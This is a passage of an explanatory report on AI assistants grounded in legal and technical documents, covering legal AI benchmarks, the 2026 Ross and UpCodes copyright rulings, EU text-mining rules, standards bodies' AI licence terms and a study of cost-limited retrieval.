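A citator might still help. The two groups of questions may differ in other ways, and a pass rate of 27% leaves plenty of room for improvement. Hicks describes another test, by the legal AI company Harvey, in which even the strongest models sometimes wrote briefs that relied on decisions that had been set aside. In part of that test, the models could search CourtListener. A citator might have caught those errors, but Hicks doesn't say how common they were.

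*NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law published in November, measures more directly what current documents add. For models that used its search tool, searching the law in force raised scores by 0.47 points on questions about repealed law and 0.11 on questions about amended law. These gains are small, since the best proprietary models scored between 7.0 and 7.8 with the tool. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.4 without searching, which suggests that it had already learned most of the statutes.

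Having the right text did not bring weaker models up to the level of the best ones. None of the 13 open-weight models scored above 4.94 with the search tool, and none scored above 5.75 even when the researchers put the relevant sections in the prompt. Better search could therefore help these models somewhat, but most of the gap between them and the best models comes from how they use the law. Thai statutes are public, so *NitiBench+* measures the value of current primary law, not of a publisher's additions to it.

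### Commercial content in other companies' assistants

Companies that don't own a legal database can now connect their assistants to one. Legal IT Insider reports that Harvey, whose customers include law firms and companies' legal departments, arranged in June 2025 to connect its assistant to LexisNexis. A year later, Harvey began offering its customers more than 9 million court opinions from CourtListener at no extra charge.

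The free source has not replaced the commercial one. On its help page, Harvey recommends its free collection as a complement to other research tools and warns that it has no unpublished opinions and may have thinner coverage of some state courts. In the formula, the LexisNexis connection should raise c for questions that depend on the missing opinions. For a well-known Supreme Court case, both sources contain the same text, so any advantage from LexisNexis would have to come from its editorial additions or better search.

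General assistants are also getting access to the free material. CourtListener became available in Anthropic's Claude in May 2026. In August, Free Law Project's *The Power of CourtListener Now Integrates With Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise* (2026) announced a similar connection to Google's legal product. Midpage, one of the legal products Vals AI tested, also works inside ChatGPT. The difference between a general assistant and a legal one therefore depends increasingly on which sources the user has connected.

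Singapore is taking a similar approach with LawNet, the Singapore Academy of Law's research service. Kwek (2026), in *Speech by the Honourable Justice Kwek Mean Luck at TechLaw Fest 2026*, announced plans to make LawNet's judgments available through other companies' legal tools. LawNet also has its own assistant, which was tested by outsiders. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research*, an account of that testing, found that the testers had to check whether the assistant's answers were complete and faithful to the cited sources, as well as correct.

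Users can be wrong about what their assistant is connected to. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a case in which lawyers for the insurer State Farm admitted that nonexistent authorities appeared across eight court filings. The lawyer who had used the AI tool believed that it checked citations and was connected to the firm's Westlaw subscription. The tool couldn't search Westlaw, which could have exposed the errors.

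None of these announcements includes evidence that the added content makes answers more accurate, and nobody seems to have published a test of one legal assistant with and without it. Harvey's customers could run a simple version of this test, because administrators can choose which sources the assistant uses. They could ask the assistant the same questions with CourtListener alone and then with LexisNexis added. Some questions should depend on overruled cases and others on unpublished opinions, where LexisNexis should help most. Questions about famous cases would serve as a control.

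Magesh and colleagues used only 202 questions, partly because LexisNexis's terms prohibited automated access and they had to paste in every question by hand. Such terms limit how precisely outsiders can measure what the databases add.

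## When may a developer copy protected documents without permission?

In the United States, a developer may copy a document without permission if copyright doesn't protect it or if the copying counts as fair use. In 2026, the Third Circuit (the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands) decided two cases that bear on how far these rules help grounded assistants. It ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that trained a legal search engine with Westlaw's headnotes, and for UpCodes, a company that posts building standards online. Both rulings concern only copyright, and a contract can forbid copying that copyright law would allow.

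### What copyright protects

Copyright protects an author's original expression, such as the wording of a text, a drawing, or sometimes the selection and arrangement of material. Originality requires only a small amount of creative choice. Copyright doesn't protect facts, ideas or procedures, however much work went into them.

A single torque value almost certainly has no copyright protection, because "1 Nm" contains no expression, even though it is an engineer's choice rather than a fact of nature. In 2004 the Third Circuit refused to protect the part numbers that the fastener maker Southco gave its screws, because Southco's own numbering rules dictated them. Copying a whole collection of values is riskier. In 1994 another appeals court protected a guide to used-car prices from a competitor that had copied most of it, because the guide's editors had used judgment to estimate each price.

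Copyright protects the wording of a service manual but not the procedure it describes. Anyone may explain in their own words how to remove a Tesla windshield, but Tesla owns the text and diagrams in its manual.

Nobody holds copyright in a court opinion, but notes added to the law may be copyrighted, depending on who wrote them. In *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Georgia had no copyright in the annotations to its official code, because a body acting for the legislature was legally their author. A private publisher can still hold copyright in notes it adds independently.

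| Material | Does copyright protect it? | What a developer may do without permission |
|---|---|---|
| One torque value | Almost certainly not | Store it and repeat it |
| A manual's text and diagrams | Yes | Describe the procedure in new words, or copy if the copying is fair use |
| A court opinion | No | Copy, index, train on and quote all of it |
| A private publisher's headnote | Yes, if it is original | Copy only if the copying is fair use |

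Unprotected facts are often inside protected documents, which is a problem for RAG developers. A system that gives a mechanic only a torque value has usually copied whole pages of the manual to find it.

### The four fair-use factors

American courts decide whether copying is fair use by weighing four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use. Courts ask whether it is commercial and whether it is transformative, meaning that it serves a different purpose from the original.
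2. The nature of the original work. Courts allow more copying from factual works than from novels or songs.
3. The amount copied, compared with the whole work.
4. The effect on the market for the original or on its value.

The law sets no percentage that is always safe to copy. Suppose a company indexes a carmaker's workshop manual without permission and charges mechanics for answers from its AI assistant. The manual's factual nature favours the company. The other three factors probably favour the carmaker, because the assistant serves the same purpose as the manual, contains all of it and could replace a subscription. If the company extracted only the torque values and then deleted the pages, it could argue that it had copied the manual only to obtain facts, which copyright doesn't protect. The carmaker could still reply that mechanics were cancelling their subscriptions.

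### How Ross used headnotes to search public opinions

Ross's search engine answered lawyers' questions with passages from about ten million court opinions and did not generate text of its own. The opinions were free of copyright, so c in the accounting formula was already high, and Ross had to raise r by improving the search.

In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) describes how Ross trained its software to tell passages that answer a legal question from passages that are merely on the same subject. Ross hired LegalEase Solutions, which wrote about 25,000 memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, which LegalEase's writers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The software learned from these 100,000 to 150,000 labelled passages.

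The writers took many of the questions from Westlaw headnotes, each of which links to the passage that supports it. For example, a headnote might state that a landlord who keeps a deposit must give the tenant written reasons. A writer could turn it into the question "Must a landlord who keeps a deposit give written reasons?" and label the linked passage "great". The passages labeled "great" were most often the ones Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

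Westlaw's editors had therefore matched thousands of legal points with the passages that support them. Ross's software could learn from those matches and apply what it learned to public opinions, without showing anyone a headnote. Proprietary annotations can thus improve a search even when all the documents being searched are public. Thomson Reuters also used the headnotes to train a Westlaw search tool, WestSearch Plus.

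Ross could have had lawyers write questions directly from the opinions, but this would have taken more time and labour. Using the headnotes may have let Ross build a better search engine than it could otherwise have afforded.

### Whether the headnotes were original

Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020. Ross closed its research platform the next year, citing the cost of the lawsuit (Brinsa, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, 2026). In 2023 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, left most of the dispute for a jury. In February 2025 he changed course and ruled for Thomson Reuters on part of the dispute (Jenner & Block, *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*, 2025).

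That ruling covered only 2,243 of the 21,787 headnotes in dispute, the ABA Journal reports, and left the rest for trial. Bibas started from 2,830 headnotes that Ross's own expert had picked out because the memo questions closely resembled them but differed from the opinions. He compared the texts and concluded that no reasonable juror could doubt that the writers had copied 2,243 of those headnotes.

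On appeal, Ross argued that a headnote is just "a short quote or paraphrase of a judicial holding", in the words of the questions reproduced in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* on the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Thomson Reuters' own guidelines gave this argument some support. Under them, editors should generally follow the court's language and keep each headnote to 800 characters where possible.

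The Third Circuit upheld Bibas's ruling on 29 September 2026. It found creativity in the editors' choices about which issue to cover, which facts and reasoning to include, and how to state the point concisely. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the court's conclusion that these choices show the "minimal 'creative spark'" that copyright requires. Brinsa notes that the court did not decide whether copyright would protect a headnote that copies an opinion word for word, since none of the 2,243 headnotes did so. A trial over the other headnotes may have to settle this, because they probably include the ones closest to the opinions.

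The Authors Alliance, a non-profit for authors who want their work to circulate widely, had supported Ross. Its response to the ruling, *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine. Under this doctrine, copyright doesn't protect the wording of an idea that people can express in only a few ways, because owning the wording would amount to owning the idea.

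The merger argument is strongest for headnotes that state a simple rule, such as a filing deadline. It is weaker for headnotes that select from a complicated set of facts, because two editors would probably write them differently. Many lines in a service manual leave at least as little choice of wording as a headnote. For example, there are few ways to tell a mechanic to tighten a screw to 1 Nm, so merger could matter more for car repair than for law.

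### Why the training was not fair use

Ross argued that its use of the headnotes was new because Westlaw shows them to lawyers, while Ross only used them to train software. The court accepted that training "arguably" made the use slightly different. But Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find the law, and Ross used them to build a product that did the same, so the court called the use "minimally transformative at best".

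Ross also competed openly with Westlaw. It ran advertisements comparing the two products, its executives hoped that lawyers would treat it as a substitute, and some law firms switched.

Ross relied on earlier cases in which courts had allowed copying as a step towards something else, but the court found those cases different. Google scanned whole libraries to build a book search tool, which served a different purpose from reading the books and could lead people to buy them. In the software cases, developers had to copy programs to reach functional parts that copyright doesn't protect. Ross already had ten million free opinions from which to write questions, and the court wrote that ease, unlike necessity, "is not a justification for copying."

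The second factor slightly favoured Ross, because the headnotes were published and largely factual. On the third, Ross pointed out that it had used only about 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. That percentage corresponds to the 21,787 headnotes in dispute, while the 2,243 headnotes in the ruling make up about 0.008%. The court still counted the factor against Ross, because each headnote is a complete work and Ross had taken more than it needed.

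According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Rules That Developers Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI*, Bibas had weighed the amount copied in Ross's favour because the public never saw the headnotes. A RAG operator might copy thousands of pages and display only two sentences. Under Bibas's approach, the short extract helps the operator on the third factor, but the appeals court's approach also requires the operator to show that it needed the pages.

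The fourth factor favoured Thomson Reuters because Ross was building a substitute in Westlaw's market. Bibas also counted the harm to a potential market for AI training data. Critics call such reasoning circular, because a publisher loses licence fees only if the developer needed a licence. The objection is weaker where publishers already sell such licences, as several medical journals do.

According to Brinsa, the opinion describes one Ross employee who posed as a solo practitioner when asking about a Westlaw account, and another who used a student account while hiding the connection to a competitor. The court said that if good faith still matters in fair use, these facts counted against Ross. On appeal, Ross did not dispute that it was responsible for LegalEase's copying, so the case does not show that buying training data from a contractor protects a developer.

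### How far the Ross ruling reaches

The Authors Alliance calls the ruling a disservice to fair use. In its earlier brief, it warned that Bibas's reasoning could deter people from copying material "to extract and report on factual information", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Amici Back AI Company's Third Circuit Appeal of Summary Judgment* (2025). That concern applies to anyone who copies protected documents to extract torque values or drug doses. But a researcher who extracts facts for a study has a better case than Ross did, because the study doesn't compete with the source.

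The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, had backed Thomson Reuters. Writing for the group, Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, sees the ruling as a warning to developers of generative AI. The best support for this view is that the court judged the training by the purpose of the finished product, a test that courts can apply as easily to a chatbot as to a search engine.

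The answer may be different for a general chatbot, because most of its purposes have nothing to do with replacing any one publisher's reference work. In June 2025, two federal trial judges in California found that training language models on books was fair use on the facts before them. The Third Circuit stressed that Ross's system was not generative. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers still expect parties in pending AI lawsuits to test the court's reasoning almost immediately. An assistant that a company builds to replace a workshop manual or a legal database looks much more like Ross's product than a general chatbot does.

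On 7 October Ross asked for an extension until 3 November to seek a rehearing by the full court, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026). It then urged the full court to revisit the panel's decision, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", as Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports. Granting a rehearing would normally set aside the panel's ruling.

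### Standards that have become law

Legislatures often adopt technical standards that private organisations wrote. For example, a building code may require steel to meet a named standard without reproducing the standard's text. Builders must then follow a document that its publisher still sells.

Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit that publishes legal material, posted many such standards online for free. ASTM, a non-profit that develops technical standards, and other standards bodies, including the National Fire Protection Association, sued it in 2013. In 2022 the trial judge allowed Public.Resource.Org to post most of the disputed standards, but excluded 32 because their text differed in substance from the version in the law. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the ruling in 2023. It held that non-commercial publication of standards incorporated into law is fair use, according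 to the Reporters Committee's *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc.* The decision did not settle whether a business could do the same.

LawNext's *Third Circuit Rules that UpCodes Publication of Incorporated Building Standards Is Likely* (2026) reports that in April 2024 the company UpCodes posted, without a licence, ten ASTM standards on steel and aluminium in construction. The International Building Code incorporates all ten, and Philadelphia and many other places have adopted that code as law. Anyone with a free UpCodes account can read the standards, and paying customers get extra features, including AI tools.

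ASTM asked for a preliminary injunction to remove the standards while the lawsuit continued. The trial court refused, and the Third Circuit upheld the refusal on 7 April 2026. The panel cited the 2023 ruling from Washington (Mealey's *3rd Circuit*, 2026).

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) summarises the court's reasoning. ASTM writes standards to spread good industry practice, while UpCodes posts them to tell people what the law requires, so the court found the use transformative even though UpCodes had not changed the standards. It made little difference that UpCodes is a business, since people could read the standards without paying. UpCodes could also copy each standard in full, including the non-mandatory parts, because these still have legal effect and may help explain the requirements.

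The court could not tell how much the posting would hurt ASTM's sales. UpCodes' copies could replace ASTM's copies of the same editions, but ASTM had since updated nine of the ten standards, and UpCodes still showed the older versions. Builders need the older versions to check compliance with codes that adopted them, but engineers who want the latest practice need the new ones, which ASTM still sells. The court also didn't know how much of ASTM's revenue came from standards incorporated into law. Because this was a preliminary ruling, evidence of serious losses could still change the result.

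The ruling rests on fair use, so the standards did not lose their copyright when they became law. The ruling is also little help with other authoritative documents. Some trade associations treat carmakers' procedures as the standard of repair, but that doesn't turn the procedures into law. NCCN's drug list is a closer case, because Medicare uses it to decide what to pay for. But using a list for payment decisions is different from adopting its text as a rule the public must obey, and neither 2026 ruling addresses that use.

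### Why Ross lost and UpCodes did not

Ross's lawyer opened the June 2026 hearing by arguing that the UpCodes decision required the court to reverse Bibas's ruling, according to a transcript from the Third Circuit (2026). The comparison seems at first to favour Ross, because UpCodes published entire works for anyone to read, while Ross never displayed a headnote.

| | Ross | UpCodes |
|---|---|---|
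| Purpose | Against fair use: same purpose as Westlaw | For fair use: telling the public what the law is |
| Nature of the work | Slightly for: published and largely factual | Strongly for: factual and part of the law |
| Amount | Against: more than Ross needed | For: readers need the whole standard |
| Market | Against: a substitute for Westlaw | Unclear: too little evidence about sales |
| Stage of the case | Final decision on fair use for 2,243 headnotes, subject to rehearing | Preliminary decision |

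Much of the difference comes from whether the copying was necessary. UpCodes couldn't show people the law without copying the standards, because the standards are part of the law. Ross could have trained its software on public judicial opinions alone. It argued that its product would widen access to the law, but the opinions were already public, and the headnotes weren't part of them.

A developer that wants to copy a closed service manual falls between the two. It can argue necessity more convincingly than Ross could, because the carmaker's specifications may not exist anywhere else. But no legislature has adopted the manual as law, and an assistant that answers mechanics' questions could replace a subscription to the manual. Courts may therefore focus on the fourth factor, where evidence about lost sales would matter a lot.

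### Training, indexing and quoting

A developer might copy a document to train a model, to build a search index, or to quote it in an answer. Each is a separate act of copying, and permission or fair use for one doesn't necessarily cover the others.

| Kind of copying | What the 2026 rulings decide | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Ross could not use original headnotes to train a competing search engine when free material would have served | Generative models, products that don't compete with the source, and documents with no free substitute |
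| Indexing | UpCodes may probably keep a searchable database of standards incorporated into law | RAG indexes of manuals, journals and other documents that aren't law |
| Quoting | UpCodes may probably show such standards in full | Extracts from other protected documents in an assistant's answers |

The most important unsettled question for grounded assistants is whether a developer may index protected text without permission. Ross indexed only public court opinions, so its case did not concern this question. Developers can cite the Google Books ruling, in which a court allowed Google to scan whole books for a search tool that displayed short snippets. Publishers can reply that a search tool leads readers to a book, while an assistant often gives them the answer, so they no longer need to consult the book. The Third Circuit's emphasis on the purpose of the finished product would favour the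 publishers.

A developer who copies a manual without permission has a stronger case if the assistant only points mechanics to a page in a manual they already own than if it reproduces the procedure. The drawback is that mechanics have to look up the page.

The Ross case didn't test quotation of protected text either, because the answers contained only public judicial opinions. A short quotation with a citation may often be fair use, especially when the assistant compares or explains sources. But thousands of short quotations to different users could together reproduce most of a manual. Restating a fact is much safer, and copyright doesn't stop an assistant from giving the right torque value in its own words. It may still be unlawful, however, for the operator to copy the manual to find that value.

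These rulings bind federal trial courts only within the Third Circuit. Courts elsewhere may find them persuasive but can decide differently.

### Text mining in the European Union

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Both exceptions require lawful access, so a developer can't use them to get past a paywall without paying.

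Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that mine text and data for scientific research. Copyright owners cannot override it by contract. A university with a journal subscription can therefore copy the articles for a text-mining study even if the subscription terms forbid it.

Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, copy works for mining and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. But owners can opt out by expressly reserving their rights. For online material, the directive's example of a suitable reservation is one made by machine-readable means. German courts have disagreed on whether ordinary sentences in a website's terms are enough. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations.

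The opt-out makes Article 4 least useful for closed documents. A carmaker or medical publisher that sells access has a strong reason to reserve its rights, and a commercial developer then needs a licence. In the United States, a court can find fair use even if the owner objects, but a developer may wait years for a ruling. Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020, and the appeals court didn't rule until 2026.

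The European exceptions also fit training better than retrieval. Analysing thousands of manuals to learn how faults relate to symptoms fits the definition of mining well. Building a RAG index also involves automated analysis, but the operator keeps the text to show or restate parts of it later, and it is uncertain whether Article 4 covers this. Training can fall outside the exception too. In November 2025, a Munich court held that the exception didn't cover song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised and could reproduce. Quoting in an answer depends on other rules, such as the exception for quotation in criticism or review.

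Developers have somewhat less freedom to copy facts in Europe, because a separate right protects databases in which the maker has invested substantially. The owner can stop others from extracting a substantial part of the database, even if copyright protects none of the entries. The EU's Court of Justice has held that money spent on collecting or checking existing data counts towards this investment, but money spent on creating data doesn't. An aggregator that gathers torque values from dozens of carmakers may therefore have a stronger database right than a carmaker that sets its own. The exceptions in Articles 3 and 4 also apply to this right, with the same opt-out for commercial mining.

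In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Public.Resource.Org and another group should have access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, because such standards form part of EU law and there was an overriding public interest in disclosure. The case concerned access to documents held by the European Commission, and the court did not decide whether a company could copy the standards into an assistant.

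## What do licences for technical documents let an AI system do?

A developer who can't rely on fair use needs a licence, and a licence can allow one use of a document while forbidding another. Technical standards specify how to design, build and test things such as steel beams and fire sprinklers. Ordinary licences for these standards let a customer read the text but usually forbid giving it to an AI system. Some of the same publishers sell assistants that answer from that text, so how likely an engineer is to get an answer from the governing standard depends heavily on which assistant they use.

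### The terms of a licence

| Term | Main choices | Effect on an assistant's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Training or retrieval | Training adds to model memory but leaves no passage to cite. Retrieval lets the system quote the text. |
| Amount | Full text or extracts | An extract may leave out an exception or a table from another page. |
| Audience | A company's staff or the public | An assistant may answer an employee but not a customer. |
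| Storage | A lasting index or temporary copies | Without its own index, the system depends on the publisher's search. |
| Updates | One edition or all revisions | A one-edition licence can lead to accurate quotations of outdated rules. |
| Attribution | Required or not | A citation to the exact clause lets the reader check the answer. |
| Exclusivity | One developer or several | Rivals of an exclusive licensee have to use substitutes. |
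| Price | Flat fee, per user or per use | A charge per use gives the system a reason to open fewer documents. |

In the accounting formula, licence terms on audience, exclusivity and updates mostly affect c, the chance that the governing document is in the corpus. Terms on storage affect both c and r, because an operator that can't build an index can't improve the search. A licence that allows only extracts can leave the model without sufficient context even when the search finds the right document.

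When a licence ends, an operator can delete a standard from a search index in minutes, but it can't easily remove the standard from a model trained on it. A publisher that wants to keep control of its text therefore has good reason to license it for retrieval but not for training.

### What standards bodies forbid

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has one of the most detailed bans on using its documents with AI. ISO's *Terms and conditions of sale* let a customer read a standard and apply it in the customer's own work. Using the standard with AI requires a separate licence from ISO, one of its national members or an authorised distributor. The ban covers training a model on the standard, prompting a model with its text, and having a model summarise, translate or restate it. The customer also needs extra permission to build the standard into a database or compliance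 software, even if only the customer's own staff use it.

ISO's ban also covers "evaluating" language models and benchmarking. A researcher who wanted to compare an assistant's answers with and without access to ISO standards would need a separate licence. ISO also reserves its rights under Article 4 of the EU copyright directive and tells customers not to rely on any statutory exception for text mining. That instruction may not bind a European university because of the EU's research exception, although Swiss law governs the licence.

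Under the subscription licence of ASTM (2026), its documents "may not be used in any way with any form of artificial intelligence". In a separate AI policy, ASTM gives ChatGPT as an example and threatens to suspend the access of customers who break the rule. Under the licence, these terms still apply after a government adopts an ASTM standard. ASTM sued UpCodes over its building standards, but UpCodes is probably allowed to post them for everyone. A builder who subscribes to ASTM could therefore be breaking a contract by pasting one of those same standards into an AI assistant.

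SAE International, which writes standards for cars and aircraft, forbids customers to enter its content into any AI tool. Its notice and that of ISA, a professional society for automation engineers, closely resemble ASTM's. IICRC (2026), which writes standards for cleaning and restoring buildings, also bans the use of AI on its documents. The problem therefore extends across very different trades.

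Licence wording is sometimes broader than the publisher can have intended. *Terms & conditions* from the IEC, ISO's counterpart for electrical technology, forbids customers to use its publications to develop any algorithm or software program, or to develop or operate an AI system. Taken literally, this would stop a programmer from using an IEC standard to write ordinary control software. The term "operate" is also vague enough that a cautious company would probably forbid asking a chatbot even one question about a standard, though that arguably isn't operating an AI system.

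ISO and the IEC let their own experts use AI when writing standards. ANSI's *ISO and IEC Publish Updated Guidance on the Use of AI* (2026) describes guidance under which acceptable uses depend on whether the tool is an individual's own, licensed by a national member, or licensed by ISO or the IEC. In separate guidance, ISO tells these experts not to enter its copyrighted works into free, public or unlicensed tools. ISO therefore seems more concerned about losing control of the text than about the use of AI itself.

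### The assistants that publishers sell

In June 2025, SAE International began giving a limited number of users access to a chat tool that answers questions using more than 12,000 of its standards. SAE's *NEW on Mobilus* (2025) lists summarising text among the tool's uses, but customers may not ask ChatGPT to summarise the same documents.

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) then added an assistant, CASI, to its subscription service. Occupational Health & Safety (2026) reports that CASI gives summarised answers with citations to official NFPA content. NFPA promises "no guesswork" but gives no error rate. Non-subscribers can read the codes for free but can't use the assistant.

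In April, Accuris, which distributes many publishers' standards, launched an assistant that answers only from documents the user already subscribes to, and only where the publisher has authorised AI use (Accuris, 2026). The assistant cites individual clauses, and Accuris doesn't train models on the standards. Two engineers who ask it the same question could get different answers because their employers have bought different standards. Unless the assistant shows them what their subscriptions don't cover, one of them may conclude that no relevant requirement exists.

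Distributors can also lose publishers. ASTM (2025) announced that it would not renew its reseller agreement with Accuris and would sell more directly to customers. In February 2026, ASTM gave its own platform, Compass, a search tool that recognises synonyms, so a search for "baseball parks" also finds "baseball fields" (ASTM (2026)). The tool should raise r, but an engineer still has to read the results. The next month, ASTM (2026) added the British Standards Institution's documents to Compass. An engineer whose design must meet both ASTM and SAE standards may have to use two systems, and neither can check one body's requirements against the other's.

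There is little evidence that these products answer better than general assistants. *AI in the Fire Sprinkler World* (Hugo, 2025) describes a test by the National Fire Sprinkler Association of its own assistant, ChatEOD. The question was about sprinklers above suspended "cloud" ceilings in the 2016 edition of an NFPA standard. GPT-5 used the 2022 edition, and Gemini left out the rule that relates the width of the gaps to the height of the ceiling. GPT-4 found the right section but did not clearly separate its binding text from the commentary. According to the association's staff, ChatEOD gave the full answer.

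A single question chosen by the seller is very weak evidence of how often each system is right. GPT-5 also ranked the four answers, and put its own last. But current, complete documents could prevent errors of this kind, if the assistant distinguishes between editions. A corpus limited to the newest text would also fail wherever the local code adopted an old edition.

### Carmakers' portals and repair databases

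The terms for repair data have much the same effect without mentioning AI. ALLDATA's terms date from 2021, before ChatGPT, but both they and MOTOR's terms ban retrieval systems, which would include a RAG index.

A start-up that wanted to match ALLDATA's own assistant might need the carmakers' permission as well as ALLDATA's. A workshop's subscription to a carmaker's portal might not be enough either, because the portal's contract may limit copying the information into other software.

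### Licences that cover many publishers

A developer who needs documents from thousands of publishers can't easily negotiate with each one. The Copyright Clearance Center, an American organisation that licenses works for many publishers, added AI rights to its annual licences for businesses in 2024. These rights let a company use participating publishers' works in AI systems internally. The company still has to obtain the documents lawfully, and the licence doesn't let it offer a public assistant. The licence would suit a manufacturer that wants to search its own library of engineering papers, but not a start-up selling answers to mechanics.

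EBSCO, which supplies journals and databases to libraries, sells a service that connects AI tools to publishers' content under customers' existing subscriptions. Redpine also provides access, but charges per use. Such intermediaries can become a new bottleneck if publishers offer AI access only through them.

Individual publishers set narrower terms. IEEE, the electrical engineers' society, lets software retrieve its open-access articles and the catalogue records of its publications through an API, only for non-commercial education and research. The IET, a British engineering institution, lets subscribers quote extracts with an acknowledgement, also for non-commercial purposes (IET, 2026). Neither licence would cover an assistant that a company sells to engineers. Academic libraries have sometimes negotiated broader terms. One licence for Swiss academic libraries lets their users put subscribed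 works into a closed AI tool and train an algorithm with them.

Most published prices are for large deals with technology companies. Wiley reported a one-off payment of $23 million in 2024 for letting an unnamed company train models on academic and professional books. Informa, which owns the publisher Taylor & Francis, announced a non-exclusive agreement with Microsoft that year, with an initial fee of more than $10 million and limits on verbatim extracts. Both deals covered whole collections, so neither price can tell us what one document is worth to an assistant. A model trained on Wiley's books may answer general engineering questions better but still be unable to show an engineer the relevant page.

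### When a user uploads a document they have paid for

Suppose an engineer buys a single-user licence for an ISO standard, uploads the PDF to a general AI assistant and asks which test a component must pass. The licence lets the engineer read the standard and apply it to the component, but the upload breaks ISO's ban on using its standards in AI prompts. The upload may also count as disclosure to a third party, for which ISO can charge three times the licence fee plus any damages. ISO marks each electronic copy with the buyer's email address, so it could trace a leaked file, but it would probably never learn of a private upload.

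An ASTM or SAE standard would put the engineer in much the same position. So would a standard sold by PECB, a training and certification company, because PECB explicitly forbids uploading. A mechanic who uploads a procedure from ALLDATA has a similar problem, because ALLDATA bans copying without written permission. Fair use might excuse a private copy under American copyright law, but the customer would still have agreed to the contract.

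Uploading solves the first problem of reliability because it gives the model the governing document. The engineer has already done the search, which was the weak point when GPT-4-Turbo answered questions about company filings. With a newer model, the gain from uploading over a good search would be smaller.

Several risks remain:

- The PDF may be an old edition. ISO's single-user licence covers one edition only, and doesn't include later ones.
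- The standard may depend on others that the engineer hasn't uploaded.
- The assistant can misuse the text, or leave out a warning as BMW's did.
- The upload helps one user. The next engineer with the same question has to buy and upload the standard again.

A customer who wants to keep to the contract can ask a general assistant how such tests usually work, without entering any text from the standard, and then look up the exact requirement. This takes longer, but the customer reads the governing text instead of a summary. The other lawful option is to use the publisher's own assistant, if it offers one.

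### Choosing evidence when access costs money

If a publisher charges each time an assistant opens a document, the assistant has to decide which documents are worth paying for. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Knowledge Is Not Free*, built an experiment around this decision. Their corpus was a public collection of 113.5 million web passages, and they gave each passage a cost according to the website it came from:

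- Wikipedia, public forums and other community sources cost 0.
- Blogs, news sites and other general web pages cost 1.
- Official, professional and restricted sources cost 4.

The tiers are inferred levels of difficulty, not real prices. GPT-4.1 mini assigned tiers to the 20,000 largest websites, which supply 73% of the passages. The researchers assigned the other million or so sites to tiers at random, in the same proportions as the large ones. The most expensive tier mixes paywalled sites with official documentation that anyone can read. For medical questions, the researchers added 18 textbooks to that tier.

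For each question, the system found 30 candidate passages and scored their relevance by how similar they were to the question. It could then spend up to a fixed budget. The team compared five rules for choosing, the best known of which treats the choice as a knapsack problem:

maximise Σ vᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ cᵢxᵢ ≤ B

Here vᵢ is the relevance of passage i, cᵢ is its cost, B is the budget, and xᵢ is 1 if the system takes the passage and 0 if it doesn't.

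An invented example shows how the rules differ. A mechanic's AI assistant has a budget of 4. It can buy either one passage from the service manual, with a relevance of 0.9 and a cost of 4, or up to four blog passages, each with a relevance of 0.5 and a cost of 1. Any two passages have a similarity of 0.5.

| Rule | Calculation | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 0.9 beats 0.5 | The manual |
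| Relevance per unit of cost | 0.9/4 = 0.225, against 0.5/1 = 0.5 | Four blog passages |
| Knapsack | 0.9, against 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 | Four blog passages |
| Knapsack with a penalty for repetition | 0.9, against 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4 | Four blog passages |
| One at a time, with penalties for cost and repetition | First choice: 0.23 for the manual, 0.25 for a blog | A blog passage, after which the manual is too expensive |

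Four of the five rules fail to select the authoritative document because they measure relevance but not authority. A similarity score can't show that the torque value in the manual is definitive and that four blogs are repeating a guess. An assistant for professional work would need to give the authoritative document extra weight, or buy it whenever a question requires an exact specification.

Wu and colleagues tested the rules with two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on three sets of general questions and two sets of medical exam questions. No rule was best in every test, and larger budgets didn't reliably improve results. Qwen did best at the largest budget in only six of the 25 combinations of rule and question set, and Llama in only four. The models could read at most 30 passages, so a larger budget mostly replaced cheap passages with expensive ones.

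The samples have only 100 questions from each set, and most scores have a margin of error of seven to ten points. Scores that noisy would rise and fall between budgets even if extra spending helped a little. The result rules out a large, steady benefit from spending more on these questions, but not a modest one.

The team then let the models decide when to buy a passage, which tier to buy it from, and when to stop. The table shows averages per question with a budget of 20. The score for general questions measures how closely an answer's wording matches the reference answer.

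| Model and questions | Score | Amount spent | Passages bought or taken free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, general (Natural Questions) | 49.9 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| Llama, general (Natural Questions) | 46.8 | 13.47 | 12.5 |
| Qwen, medical (MedQA) | 68.0 | 5.08 | 1.3 |
| Llama, medical (MedQA) | 60.0 | 18.39 | 4.8 |

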